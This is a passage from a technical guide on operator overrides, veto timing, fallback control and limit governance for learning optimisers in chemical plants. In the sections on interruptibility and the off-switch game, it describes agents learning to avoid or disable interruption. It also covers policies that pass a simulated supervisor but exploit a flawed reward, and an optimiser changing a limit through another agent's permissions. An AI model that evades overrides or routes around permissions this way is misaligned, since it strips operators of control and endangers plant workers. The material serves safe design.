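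When each reactor test takes a day, an hour of computing matters less than the choice of L, which CoLSafe leaves to the user. Process engineers should base L on the worst physical effect they can think of, such as a by-product starting to evaporate, and not on the slope measured so far. Many plants respond slowly, so engineers can also catch a problem during a test. If the reactor moves from 130 towards 136 °C in small steps, with a pause after each for the pressure to settle, the gauge will show the steeper rise at 134 °C, while the pressure is still 0.9 bar below the limit. The software can then cancel the test and lower the target. This works only if the pressure responds before the next step and the reactor can cool down in time, so engineers have to check both before the first test.

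## Designing overrides, vetoes and fallback control

A safety filter can reject an operator's setpoint, and monitoring software can cancel a cautious test. In both cases, the operator no longer has final authority. Engineers have to decide in advance which people and systems can override others, because there is no time to argue about it during a disturbance.

### Who can stop whom

The operator can stop the optimiser at any time, without giving a reason. The stop must work even when the optimiser has failed, so it belongs in the control system, where it makes the lower-level controllers ignore the optimiser's setpoints. The protection system can override both the operator and the optimiser by shutting the plant down. Software may also block an operator's command that would take the plant past a hard limit.

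Letting software refuse an operator's command is controversial, although interlocks in protection systems already do it. One argument in favour is that people make slips. An operator who means to enter a target of 137 °C may type 173 °C, and a filter can reject the entry before the heater responds. The safety proof for filters also depends on refusal, because it covers only actions the filter has checked.

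The argument against is that the operator may have information the software lacks. Suppose the example reactor's cooling coil starts to leak water into contents that react with water. The operator has to stop the feed and shut off the coolant, even if the temperature then goes above 140 °C for a while. The filter has no information about the leak and would increase the coolant flow. Normal limits can also be wrong for unusual phases of operation. According to Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, plants commonly suspend some automatic safety functions briefly during start-ups, shutdowns and process transitions, and rely on a team of operators, managers and specialists instead.

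On balance, it seems right for the filter to reject commands in normal operation, but only if they would cross a hard limit. It should not reject a command for being expensive or unusual. When it does reject one, it should show the operator which limit is involved and the nearest allowed value. It should never block a shutdown.

Engineers can prepare an emergency manual mode that takes a deliberate second action to enter. In this mode the optimiser is off and the filter only warns, but the protection system still trips the reactor at 150 °C. The operator with the leaking coil could then close the coolant valve and would have up to 10 °C of margin before the trip to deal with the consequences. Who may approve such a mode is partly a legal question.

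### How much time a human veto needs

A veto protects a limit only if the operator can notice the problem, work out what to do and act before the plant gets there. Suppose each step of the example reactor takes one minute, the temperature is 136 °C and a fault makes it rise by r degrees per step. The reactor reaches 140 °C after

(140 − 136)/r = 4/r steps.

| Rise per one-minute step | Time to the 140 °C limit | Time to the 150 °C trip |
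|---|---|---|
| 6 °C (full heating, worst disturbance) | Under 1 minute | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 °C | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 0.4 °C | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 0.2 °C | 20 minutes | 70 minutes |

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports how long operators at three companies took to respond to critical alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. For the 12 alarms tested, the average time ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes. All 98 attempts succeeded within the allowed time of 10 to 30 minutes. The drills did not measure the time an operator needs to notice an alarm or the chance of missing it.

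Diagnosis takes longer when the cause is unclear. Bridges and colleagues cite older data from nuclear control rooms, which suggest that an operator has a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis with 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. They recommend allowing more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 minutes if somebody has to go into the plant. The allowance should also be no more than half the time the process takes to cause harm.

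If the temperature rises by 1 °C per minute, half the available time is 2 minutes, which is shorter than the fastest average response time in the drills. Operators have enough time to respond from the control room only if the temperature rises more slowly than 0.4 °C per minute, or 0.2 °C per minute if they have to respond in the plant. If it rises faster, a person watching the reactor cannot be relied on to keep it within the 140 °C limit, so a filter has to do it.

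Engineers can give operators more time by slowing the optimiser down. If it can raise its target by at most 0.2 °C per minute, the operator has about 20 minutes to catch a wrong target before the reactor reaches the limit. The optimiser can also announce a change 15 minutes before making it, so that the operator can object first. Neither measure helps if the heater sticks fully on.

### How much credit an operator's response earns

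When engineers add up a plant's layers of protection, they give limited credit to an alarm and the operator's response to it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the limit at a tenfold reduction in risk. A company that claims more has to treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as a safety instrumented system, and meet all the requirements for one.

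Bridges and colleagues allow even the factor of 10 only if there are written instructions for the response, training for everyone who might have to carry it out, and regular drills or another form of validation. They exclude situations that require the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault. Their scoring method starts from an error probability of 0.08% and multiplies it by about 27 if an operator practises the response once a year, which gives 2.2%. If the available time is also barely adequate, the method multiplies this by another 10, which gives 22%, too high for the response to receive any credit.

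The operator's response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other layers. HSE (2016) notes that it often isn't, because the operator may rely on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, use the same valve as another layer, or be busy with something else. An operator who supervises an optimiser through the optimiser's own screen has the first of these problems.

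Bridges and colleagues also give operators no credit for correcting their own earlier mistakes, because tiredness or a misunderstanding may still be present. This matters for optimisers that only recommend setpoints. If operator B approves a bad setpoint, that approval is part of the cause, so the analysis should not count on B to respond correctly to the alarm. In the earlier calculation for the example reactor, removing the operator's factor of 10 raises the accident frequency from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000. Requiring approval for every setpoint may still prevent some bad ones, but engineers can't credit the same operator for both the approval and the alarm response.

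### What happens when nobody answers

An optimiser that asks operators for approval needs a rule for what happens if they don't respond in time. Treating silence as rejection loses some of the benefit whenever operators are busy, while treating it as acceptance lets every proposal through when nobody is watching the screen. A sensible general rule is that a timeout should leave the plant with at least as much protection as it had before.

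| Waiting for | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|
| Approval of a move closer to a limit | The software withdraws the recommendation |
| Approval of a move that reduces no margin | The move may go ahead, if the crew has agreed to this in advance |
| Review of an operator's clamp | The clamp stays and the software asks again |
| Restart after an operator's stop | The optimiser stays off |
| Renewal of an interlock bypass | The interlock returns to service |
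| The optimiser's regular heartbeat signal | The fallback controller takes over |

The software still has to check every move that goes ahead by default against the hard limits, and it shouldn't record the operator's silence as approval.

Some tools give the operator several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, GridOptions, as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. GridOptions shows evidence for and against each option. The operator has to choose, so a lack of response never counts as acceptance. This is meant to keep operators from trusting the software too much or ignoring it. Comparing options takes more of the operator's attention, so this approach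 suits occasional decisions about a power grid better than a setpoint that changes every few minutes.

### Overriding one variable

An operator may want to take over one variable and leave the rest to the optimiser, but this can invalidate the safety checks on the remaining variables. Suppose the optimiser controls the reactor's feed, heating and cooling, and the operator holds the coolant valve in one position because it has started to stick. The filter may have approved the current feed rate assuming that full cooling would be available later. It now has to recalculate which feed rates are safe with the valve held in place. If none is, the software should alert the operator and hand the whole reactor to the fallback controller.

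When the software asks the operator for a reason, a short list of codes is enough, such as "bad reading", "equipment problem", "too close to a limit", "too many moves", "testing" and "not sure". "Not sure" is important because an operator who has to choose a reason to close a window may otherwise pick one at random. The codes are a starting point for the checks that separate preferences from faults, but they don't replace those checks.

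### Handing over to the fallback controller and back

When the optimiser stops, the fallback controller should take over without a sudden change in the controls. Smooth transfer is one of eight safety mechanisms that Google built into its data-centre cooling controller. Usually, the fallback controller tracks the plant while inactive, so that it starts from the current settings and moves gradually to its own.

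In the example reactor, suppose the optimiser fails at 137 °C with u = 0, and the fallback controller is the gentle policy (k = 1/4) with a target of 130 °C. An immediate switch changes u from 0 to −3.5, a large jump for a policy that operator A chose for its small moves. It is better to start the target at 136.5 °C and lower it by half a degree per step. The first value of u is then −0.25, and the temperature peaks at about 138.8 °C even under the worst disturbances. Starting the target at 137 °C would also avoid the jump, but the gentle policy is not safe at that target.

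Engineers therefore have to check the transfer to the fallback controller as well as the controller itself, starting from every state in which the optimiser might fail. A smooth transfer matters less in an emergency. If the reactor is already above its limit, applying full cooling at once is better than increasing it gradually.

After a stop, a person should decide whether to restart the optimiser. Otherwise, it could switch itself back on as soon as the readings look normal and repeat the action that led to the stop. HSE applies the same principle to protection systems, where a trip should not reset itself unless the company can justify an automatic reset. An interlock does reset itself, because it blocks an action only while the dangerous condition lasts.

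The reason the optimiser stopped should determine who may restart it. After an ordinary override, the operator on shift can restart it. After a failed sensor, a software fault or a model error, a control engineer should confirm the repair before the restart. After a trip, the optimiser should stay off until the investigation has ruled it out as a cause or someone has corrected it. In each case, the optimiser can begin by only recommending setpoints, then control the plant within a narrow range around the current temperature, and return to its full range once its predictions have proved accurate.

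### Temporary bypasses

A bypass suspends part of the protection system, for example so that technicians can test a sensor. It is more dangerous than overriding the optimiser because it removes a layer of protection. In the earlier calculation, the reactor's trip fails one time in a hundred, so the accident rate is 100 times as high while the trip is bypassed. An eight-hour bypass therefore carries as much risk as 33 days of normal operation, and one forgotten for a year carries as much as 100 years.

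CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from the American chemical industry's process safety centre, recommends a timer that restores a bypassed interlock after a set period. It also recommends automating the bypasses needed for start-up so that operators don't have to apply them by hand. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains that the international standard for safety instrumented systems calls for a time limit on each bypass and compensating measures while it lasts.

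The optimiser can provide one of these measures. When a trip is bypassed, the optimiser should switch off or keep a wider margin to the limit, and operator preferences should not be able to narrow that margin. The protection system must therefore signal the bypass to the optimiser. The optimiser does not need to send anything back, and it should have no way to start, extend or cancel a bypass.

### How learning can distort a veto

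An optimiser that keeps learning may change its behaviour because people stop it, even if its reward doesn't include overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Fetching boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

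If one shift keeps stopping a plant's optimiser during sensor maintenance, the optimiser may learn to avoid the conditions that usually precede that maintenance. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an optimiser has a general reason to avoid human intervention when it treats its goal as settled and the intervention as outside interference rather than a correction.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, rather than as part of the task. Let π be the learned policy and π_INT the policy that applies during an interruption, such as full cooling. I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state s. The controller then chooses action a with probability

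θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s),

where θ is the probability that a call for an interruption takes effect. The policy π is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while π still becomes as good, in the long run, as the best policy for a plant in which nobody ever interrupts. In other words, the controller obeys interruptions but learns as if each one were the last.

### Why the update rule matters

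Whether a controller has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods. Both keep a table Q(s, a) of the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a_next is the action the controller actually carries out there. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows, including any interruptions.

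Suppose each step at 130 °C earns 0.9, each step spent moving to 137 °C or staying there earns 1, and γ = 0.5. Without interruptions, staying at 130 °C is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and going to 137 °C is worth 2. Now suppose the operator overrides the optimiser every time the reactor reaches 137 °C. The override step earns nothing and returns the reactor to 130 °C.

Under Sarsa, going to 137 °C is now worth 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 1.45. That is less than 1.8, so the optimiser learns to stay at 130 °C, where nobody overrides it. Q-learning uses the value of its own best action at 137 °C, not the override, so its estimate remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and it keeps going to 137 °C.

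Sarsa needs only a small change. When an interruption occurs, the update uses an action drawn from the learned policy instead of the one carried out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, which they call Safe-Sarsa, is safely interruptible, as is Q-learning. Deleting the interrupted periods from the data instead can introduce its own bias. For instance, if operators override the reactor at 137 °C only when the pressure starts to rise, the remaining data will make 137 °C look better than it is.

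The proofs assume a finite number of states and a controller that keeps trying every action in every state. But in a real plant, a controller that people always interrupt at 137 °C never finds out what would have happened without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, especially early on. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, an interruption fails 10% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 1% of the time after 10,000. A plant's override has to work every time, so the optimiser has to learn about the actions it never gets to try in a simulator, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

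Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that how an agent responds to modified actions depends on which next action enters the update, not on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. They tested four methods in two small grid worlds. In one, the controller could disable its off switch to avoid interruptions. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

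| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own intended action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those that collect the most reward, so they account for every effect of an interruption. But as the last column shows, a method that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage it does to its own equipment. Plant software should learn about a worn valve that no longer opens fully, because the valve is part of the plant, but it should not learn from an operator's override, which is an outside change.

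Langlois and Everitt also tested a veto that depends on simulation. A supervisor simulated the controller's policy before letting it do a real task, and stopped it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor stopped it each time. Q-learning received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious. Engineers who train an optimiser for total reward behind a simulated check should keep some tests out of the training.

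### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible optimiser is indifferent to overrides. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would do better by allowing overrides. In their game, a robot is considering an action without knowing its value, U, to a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide.

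Suppose an optimiser proposes raising the reactor to 137 °C. It estimates a 70% chance that this is worth $100 to the operator and a 30% chance that it costs the operator $100. Acting immediately is worth $70 − $30 = $40 on average. If the operator knows which case applies and blocks only the harmful one, asking first is worth $70 on average, so leaving the operator in control adds $30.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. But if the operator decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 70 − 100e dollars. At e = 0.3 this equals the $40 from acting immediately, and above that the optimiser would do better to bypass the operator. If it were certain that the move was worth $100, any chance of a mistake would make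 bypassing the operator better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, under several models of imperfect human judgement, a robot without uncertainty does not defer.

The game also makes the strong assumptions that the robot's only goal is to benefit the person and that the person's decision is its only further source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, whereas an optimiser may read hundreds of sensors that the operator isn't watching. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

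In the main reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a robot's willingness to be switched off depends on its model of what people want, and people need an off switch most when that model is wrong. In his example, a programming error reverses a sign in the reward of 10% of robots. Half of these faulty robots ignore the order to stop and cause a loss of 50, which makes the robots harmful on average, whatever orders people give. If the robots have a built-in rule to obey the order, people can get an average benefit of 0.9. But the rule fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the order works.

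Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something much smaller than a correct model of human values, such as one verified module. This suits a plant well, because engineers can put the stop outside the optimiser and block its access to the switch, the alarms and the fallback controller. The off-switch game is still useful for deciding when an optimiser should ask for approval, but it does not justify letting the optimiser control its own shutdown.

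### Which overrides may change the optimiser

An optimiser can be safely interruptible and still learn operators' preferences if overrides affect its learning only through the preference model. The policy's own updates ignore overrides, and the preference model receives only those the operator has confirmed as preferences. Suppose operator A overrides the reactor at 137 °C because A prefers 130 °C. An optimiser that ignored every override would keep proposing 137 °C. With this design, once A confirms the preference, the preference model changes the reward, and the optimiser learns to run at 130 °C because A prefers it, rather than to avoid overrides.

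The following rule puts this into practice:

| Event | What may change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Override confirmed as a preference | The preference model, by one comparison | At the next scheduled update |
| Override caused by a faulty sensor, a wrong model or a missing limit | Whatever engineers correct | After they have approved the correction |
| Override that nobody has explained yet | Nothing | Once somebody has classified it |
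| Command refused by the filter or an interlock | Nothing in the preference model; engineers review repeated refusals | At the next review |
| Emergency action or trip | Nothing in the preference model | Engineers decide on other changes after the investigation |

Emergency actions are excluded because they show what the operator thought the emergency required, rather than how the operator likes the plant to run. Once engineers have checked the sensors, measurements recorded during any of these events can still improve the plant model, because the reactor responds to cooling in the same way regardless of who ordered it. The measurements should not be used to loosen the filter's disturbance bound without an engineer's approval.

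An override takes effect immediately, so the operator does not have to wait for a policy update. It stays in force as a temporary instruction and leaves the learned policy unchanged. Scheduled updates, perhaps once a week, give the software time to retrain the policy and check it against every hard limit, including during the transfer to the fallback controller. The new policy should start while the plant is steady, and operators should get a short note explaining what has changed. Engineers should keep the previous policy ready to restore if the new one leads to more overrides.

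## Who may change a limit: standards and law

A confirmed override can change the optimiser's preference model within a week, without an engineer's signature. Changing the example reactor's 140 °C limit should be much harder. Operators know which runs they like but not at what temperature a runaway reaction would begin, and a wrong limit could injure people on every shift.

Permission to adapt a preference therefore has to be separate from permission to change a limit, in the software as well as in the company's rules. If the optimiser's account can write to the table of limits, a programming error or an intruder could raise a limit without anybody having decided to. The optimiser should be able to read the limits but not write them. One way to divide the permissions for the example reactor is:

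| Change | Who decides | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A target or pace within the approved range | The operator | The software checks the complete policy against 140 °C |
| An operator's own tighter bound | The operator | The software checks that the plant can still meet its other limits |
| The range of preferences the optimiser may learn | Process and control engineers | Management of change |
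| The filter's model or disturbance bound | Process and control engineers | Management of change, with a new safety proof |
| The 140 °C operating limit | Plant engineers, with safety engineers | Management of change, with a new hazard analysis |
| The 150 °C trip | Safety engineers | Management of change, under the rules for protection systems |

### How a plant changes a limit

Management of change is a plant's procedure for reviewing a modification before making it. The US process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, legally requires it at plants that handle large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals. The company must consider the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. It must also train the people affected before the change takes effect, and update its safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower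 limits of the process.

The standard leaves the division of work to the company. A request to raise the reactor's limit from 140 to 142 °C might go as follows:

1. **Propose.** A process engineer writes the request and explains the reason. Operator B may have suggested it, and the optimiser can supply the shadow price, but a named person has to take responsibility for the request.
2. **Review.** Safety, control and maintenance engineers examine it, along with operators from other shifts. They would note, for instance, that if a fault heats the reactor by 1 °C per minute, it now reaches the trip from the limit in 8 minutes instead of 10.
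3. **Test.** Control engineers repeat the filter's safety proof with the new limit. They simulate every stored policy and the transfer to the fallback controller, then raise the real temperature in small steps.
4. **Record.** The company keeps the old and new values, the reasons, the names of those who approved the change and the software versions. A temporary change also gets an end date.

Putting every learned update through this procedure would practically stop the learning. But if no update went through it, many small ones could add up to a large change that nobody had reviewed. The US standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the original design specification. A similar exemption could work for preferences. Engineers would give a single approval to the whole range of targets, paces and weights that the optimiser may use. Updates within that range would need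 only the automatic checks, and widening the range would require the full procedure.

### More risk without a changed limit

Approving the range requires a hazard analysis, because preferences can affect the risk even when every limit stays the same. With 0.1 demands on the trip a year and no credit for the operator's alarm response, the example reactor's accident frequency was 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years. Suppose the optimiser then learns that most operators prefer a hotter reactor. In normal operation, it still respects the 140 °C limit. But a fault that heats the reactor by 16 °C, which would have peaked at 146 °C from a starting point of 130 °C, now takes it from 137 °C past the trip. If demands rise to 0.5 a year, the frequency becomes

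0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per year,

or once in 200 years. The accident is five times as likely, although nobody has changed a limit. To return to the original figure, the trip would have to fail on no more than one demand in 500, which would raise its required safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 2. That could mean extra sensors and valves or more frequent testing.

The average can also hide differences between operators. If A's style leads to 0.1 demands a year and B's to 0.9, and they work equal hours, the average is 0.5, but an hour with B in charge is nine times as risky as an hour with A. The crew may also change, so the analysis should assume that everybody uses the riskiest settings in the approved range, which here gives a frequency of 0.009 per year. Above one demand a year, the trip no longer counts as a low-demand function under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic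 protection systems. Engineers then have to assess it by its dangerous failures per hour instead of using this simple multiplication.

IEC 61511, which applies the general standard to process plants, requires companies to compare the actual demand rate with the one they assumed. This comparison is necessary but slow, because at 0.5 demands a year the second demand comes after four years on average. Engineers should therefore also track earlier signs, such as the hours spent above 138 °C, excursions past 140 °C and how often the filter intervenes.

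### Independence and bypasses

Under IEC 61508, a company must keep its ordinary control system separate from and independent of the protection system unless it builds the control system to safety standards. IEC 61511 applies the same principle to process plants. The two systems may exchange information if this cannot compromise the protection. Before they share a device whose failure would both cause a dangerous situation and disable the response to it, an analysis must show that the overall risk is acceptable. For the example reactor, the simplest solution is to give the trip its own thermometer, which the optimiser may read but must have no way to recalibrate.

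IEC 61511 allows a company to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection layer in the ordinary control system, including a safety filter that runs there. Even a flawless mathematical proof of the filter does not cover a crashed computer or an error in the code. If the filter runs on the same computer as the optimiser, it should get no credit for stopping a fault in that computer.

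IEC 61511 requires more for bypasses than the time limit and compensating measures mentioned earlier. A hazard analysis must show that those measures reduce the risk enough, and each bypass must be authorised and logged. The preference model should not receive bypass records, because an optimiser that learns from control-room logs could treat a frequent bypass as a preference. If operators bypass the same trip every week, the trip may be badly set or the sensor faulty, and an engineer should investigate.

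### AI in functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protection equipment working correctly. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, barely covers AI. Its part on software rates AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for functions at SIL 2 and above, and contains little guidance on learned controllers.

TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, January 2024) is a technical report on functional safety and AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. An optimiser behind a fixed filter and an independent trip is an example of the second. TR 5469 also classifies AI by its influence on safety, with a category for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. An optimiser that increases demands on a trip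 seems to belong in that category, even if it has no connection to the trip.

TR 5469 is guidance, not mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, the safest choice is to keep learned components out of safety functions and use the established standards for the equipment that protects against those components.

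### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The design should help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

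Many optimisers may not count as high-risk. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified which AI systems are safety components. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that recommends ways to save energy will often be excluded. The status of one that writes setpoints to a reactor is less clear, because the amended articles do not specify whether to assess a failure with or without the plant's independent protection.

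A safety component qualifies only if it is also used in a listed area, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III), or belongs to a product, such as certain pressure equipment, that needs a third-party assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

The filter is meant to prevent harm, so it would be a safety component if it were an AI system. A fixed rule such as u ≤ 2(139 − T) probably isn't an AI system, because the AI Act is not meant to cover rules that people alone have written. A filter that learns its boundary from data could well be one. If it counted as high-risk, Article 14 would apply to it too, and its designers would have to reconcile people's right to disregard its output with its ability to block their commands.

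Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the first conformity assessment, so they don't require a new assessment. The provider could document a range of preferences that engineers have approved in advance as changes of this kind.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closest to distinguishing preferences from limits. It covers machines such as pumps, compressors and agitators rather than the chemical process as a whole. Under section 1.2.1 of its Annex III, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay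 within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning need a third-party assessment, which is another practical reason to keep the learning outside them.

As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Requirements | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
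| AI Act, high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act dates mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. It also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which accounts for the last row. High-risk systems on the market before the AI Act dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an optimiser installed in 2027 could stay outside the new rules for years.

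### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes. Nine agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. The guidance concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It advises companies to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines, which also helps a preference model distinguish an operator's actions from the optimiser's.

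CISA and its partners recommend testing AI away from the running plant, then on more realistic equipment, and finally in production. They also want companies' existing safety procedures to cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace a failed system. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest using the existing change management process. That process works for a proposal to replace a pump, but not for a setpoint that changes every few minutes. Approving a range for the setpoint in advance is more practical.

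The guidance suggests that companies can move software safety thresholds from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as they gain experience. But an anomaly detector learns what is normal, so if operators' preferences gradually make the reactor hotter, it may come to treat 139 °C as normal. Such a detector can be a useful supplement to the 140 °C limit but should not replace it.

### China's work on testing industrial agents

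In China, much of the current work concerns industrial agents, AI systems that can plan and carry out factory tasks. 冀 (2026), in *5G+工业互联网*, reports that companies presented working pilots in water supply, dyeing and some kinds of manufacturing at a conference in Wuhan in November 2026, but that agents were not yet in widespread use. In the dyeing project, engineers built experienced dyers' knowledge into a group of agents. One speaker warned that much factory knowledge exists only in senior workers' heads, so a general-purpose model can easily make bad decisions.

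Testing methods are still at an early stage. In January 2026, the China Western Development Promotion Association began drafting a standard for evaluating how industrial agents work together across platforms. The explanatory note, 中国西部开发促进会's *《工业智能体跨平台协同评价规范》团体标准编制说明* (2026), describes a lack of common measures and methods, which makes results hard to compare. The draft is meant to cover effectiveness, safety and compatibility. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reported that reliability testing was also on the agenda of a Beijing conference on 1–3 December.

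The government has also issued eight national guidance documents on connecting agents, which cover identity management, interaction and the use of tools, among other topics (马, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). Identity matters because one industrial agent may hold the permissions of several jobs, as a security executive warned in Wuhan. Suppose a plant's optimiser has no permission to change the 140 °C limit but can instruct a maintenance agent that does. The optimiser could then change the limit through that agent, even though its own permissions look correct. Tests of connected agents should therefore include attempts to change a limit through every agent the optimiser can reach.

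## Deployed systems: cooling plants and chemical plants

Several companies already let learned software choose settings for cooling systems and chemical plants, with fixed limits and a conventional controller around it. Their accounts show which safeguards engineers rely on in practice and how hard it is to write down all of a plant's limits. Every safeguard described so far depends on having that complete list.

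### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and entered them by hand. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether software could achieve similar energy savings on its own.

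By August 2018, a new version controlled the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety limits. Google surrounded it with eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
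|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Eliminates actions in which the software has little confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud, then again in the local control system |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the data centre in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation |
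| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the AI is off |
| Human override | Lets operators supersede any AI action at any time |

Only the first two can stop a bad action before it reaches the equipment. Monitoring and failover respond after a violation has happened, so they can shorten it but can't enforce a hard limit.

Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, the reported improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The improvement was measured in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the data centres' performance before AI control. This measure accounts for changes in the amount of cooling, and averaging over twelve months evens out seasonal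 differences. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of an unusually cool year or improvements to the equipment.

### From data centres to other buildings

Google and DeepMind next applied the method to buildings they did not run. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting system, BCOOLER, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

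Both sites have chillers, which use electricity to cool the water that circulates through the building, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. If the towers work harder, they send colder water to the chillers, which then need less power. The best balance depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs. Trane's conventional controller, a set of hand-written rules, kept the target temperature for the tower water fixed. BCOOLER varied the target and usually set it lower.

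BCOOLER's actions had 12 dimensions, including water temperatures, flow rates and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers in use. Its reward was simply the negative of the plant's energy use. It also had two kinds of limit:

- **59 limits on actions**, such as a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). The software can guarantee these, because it never has to propose an action outside them.
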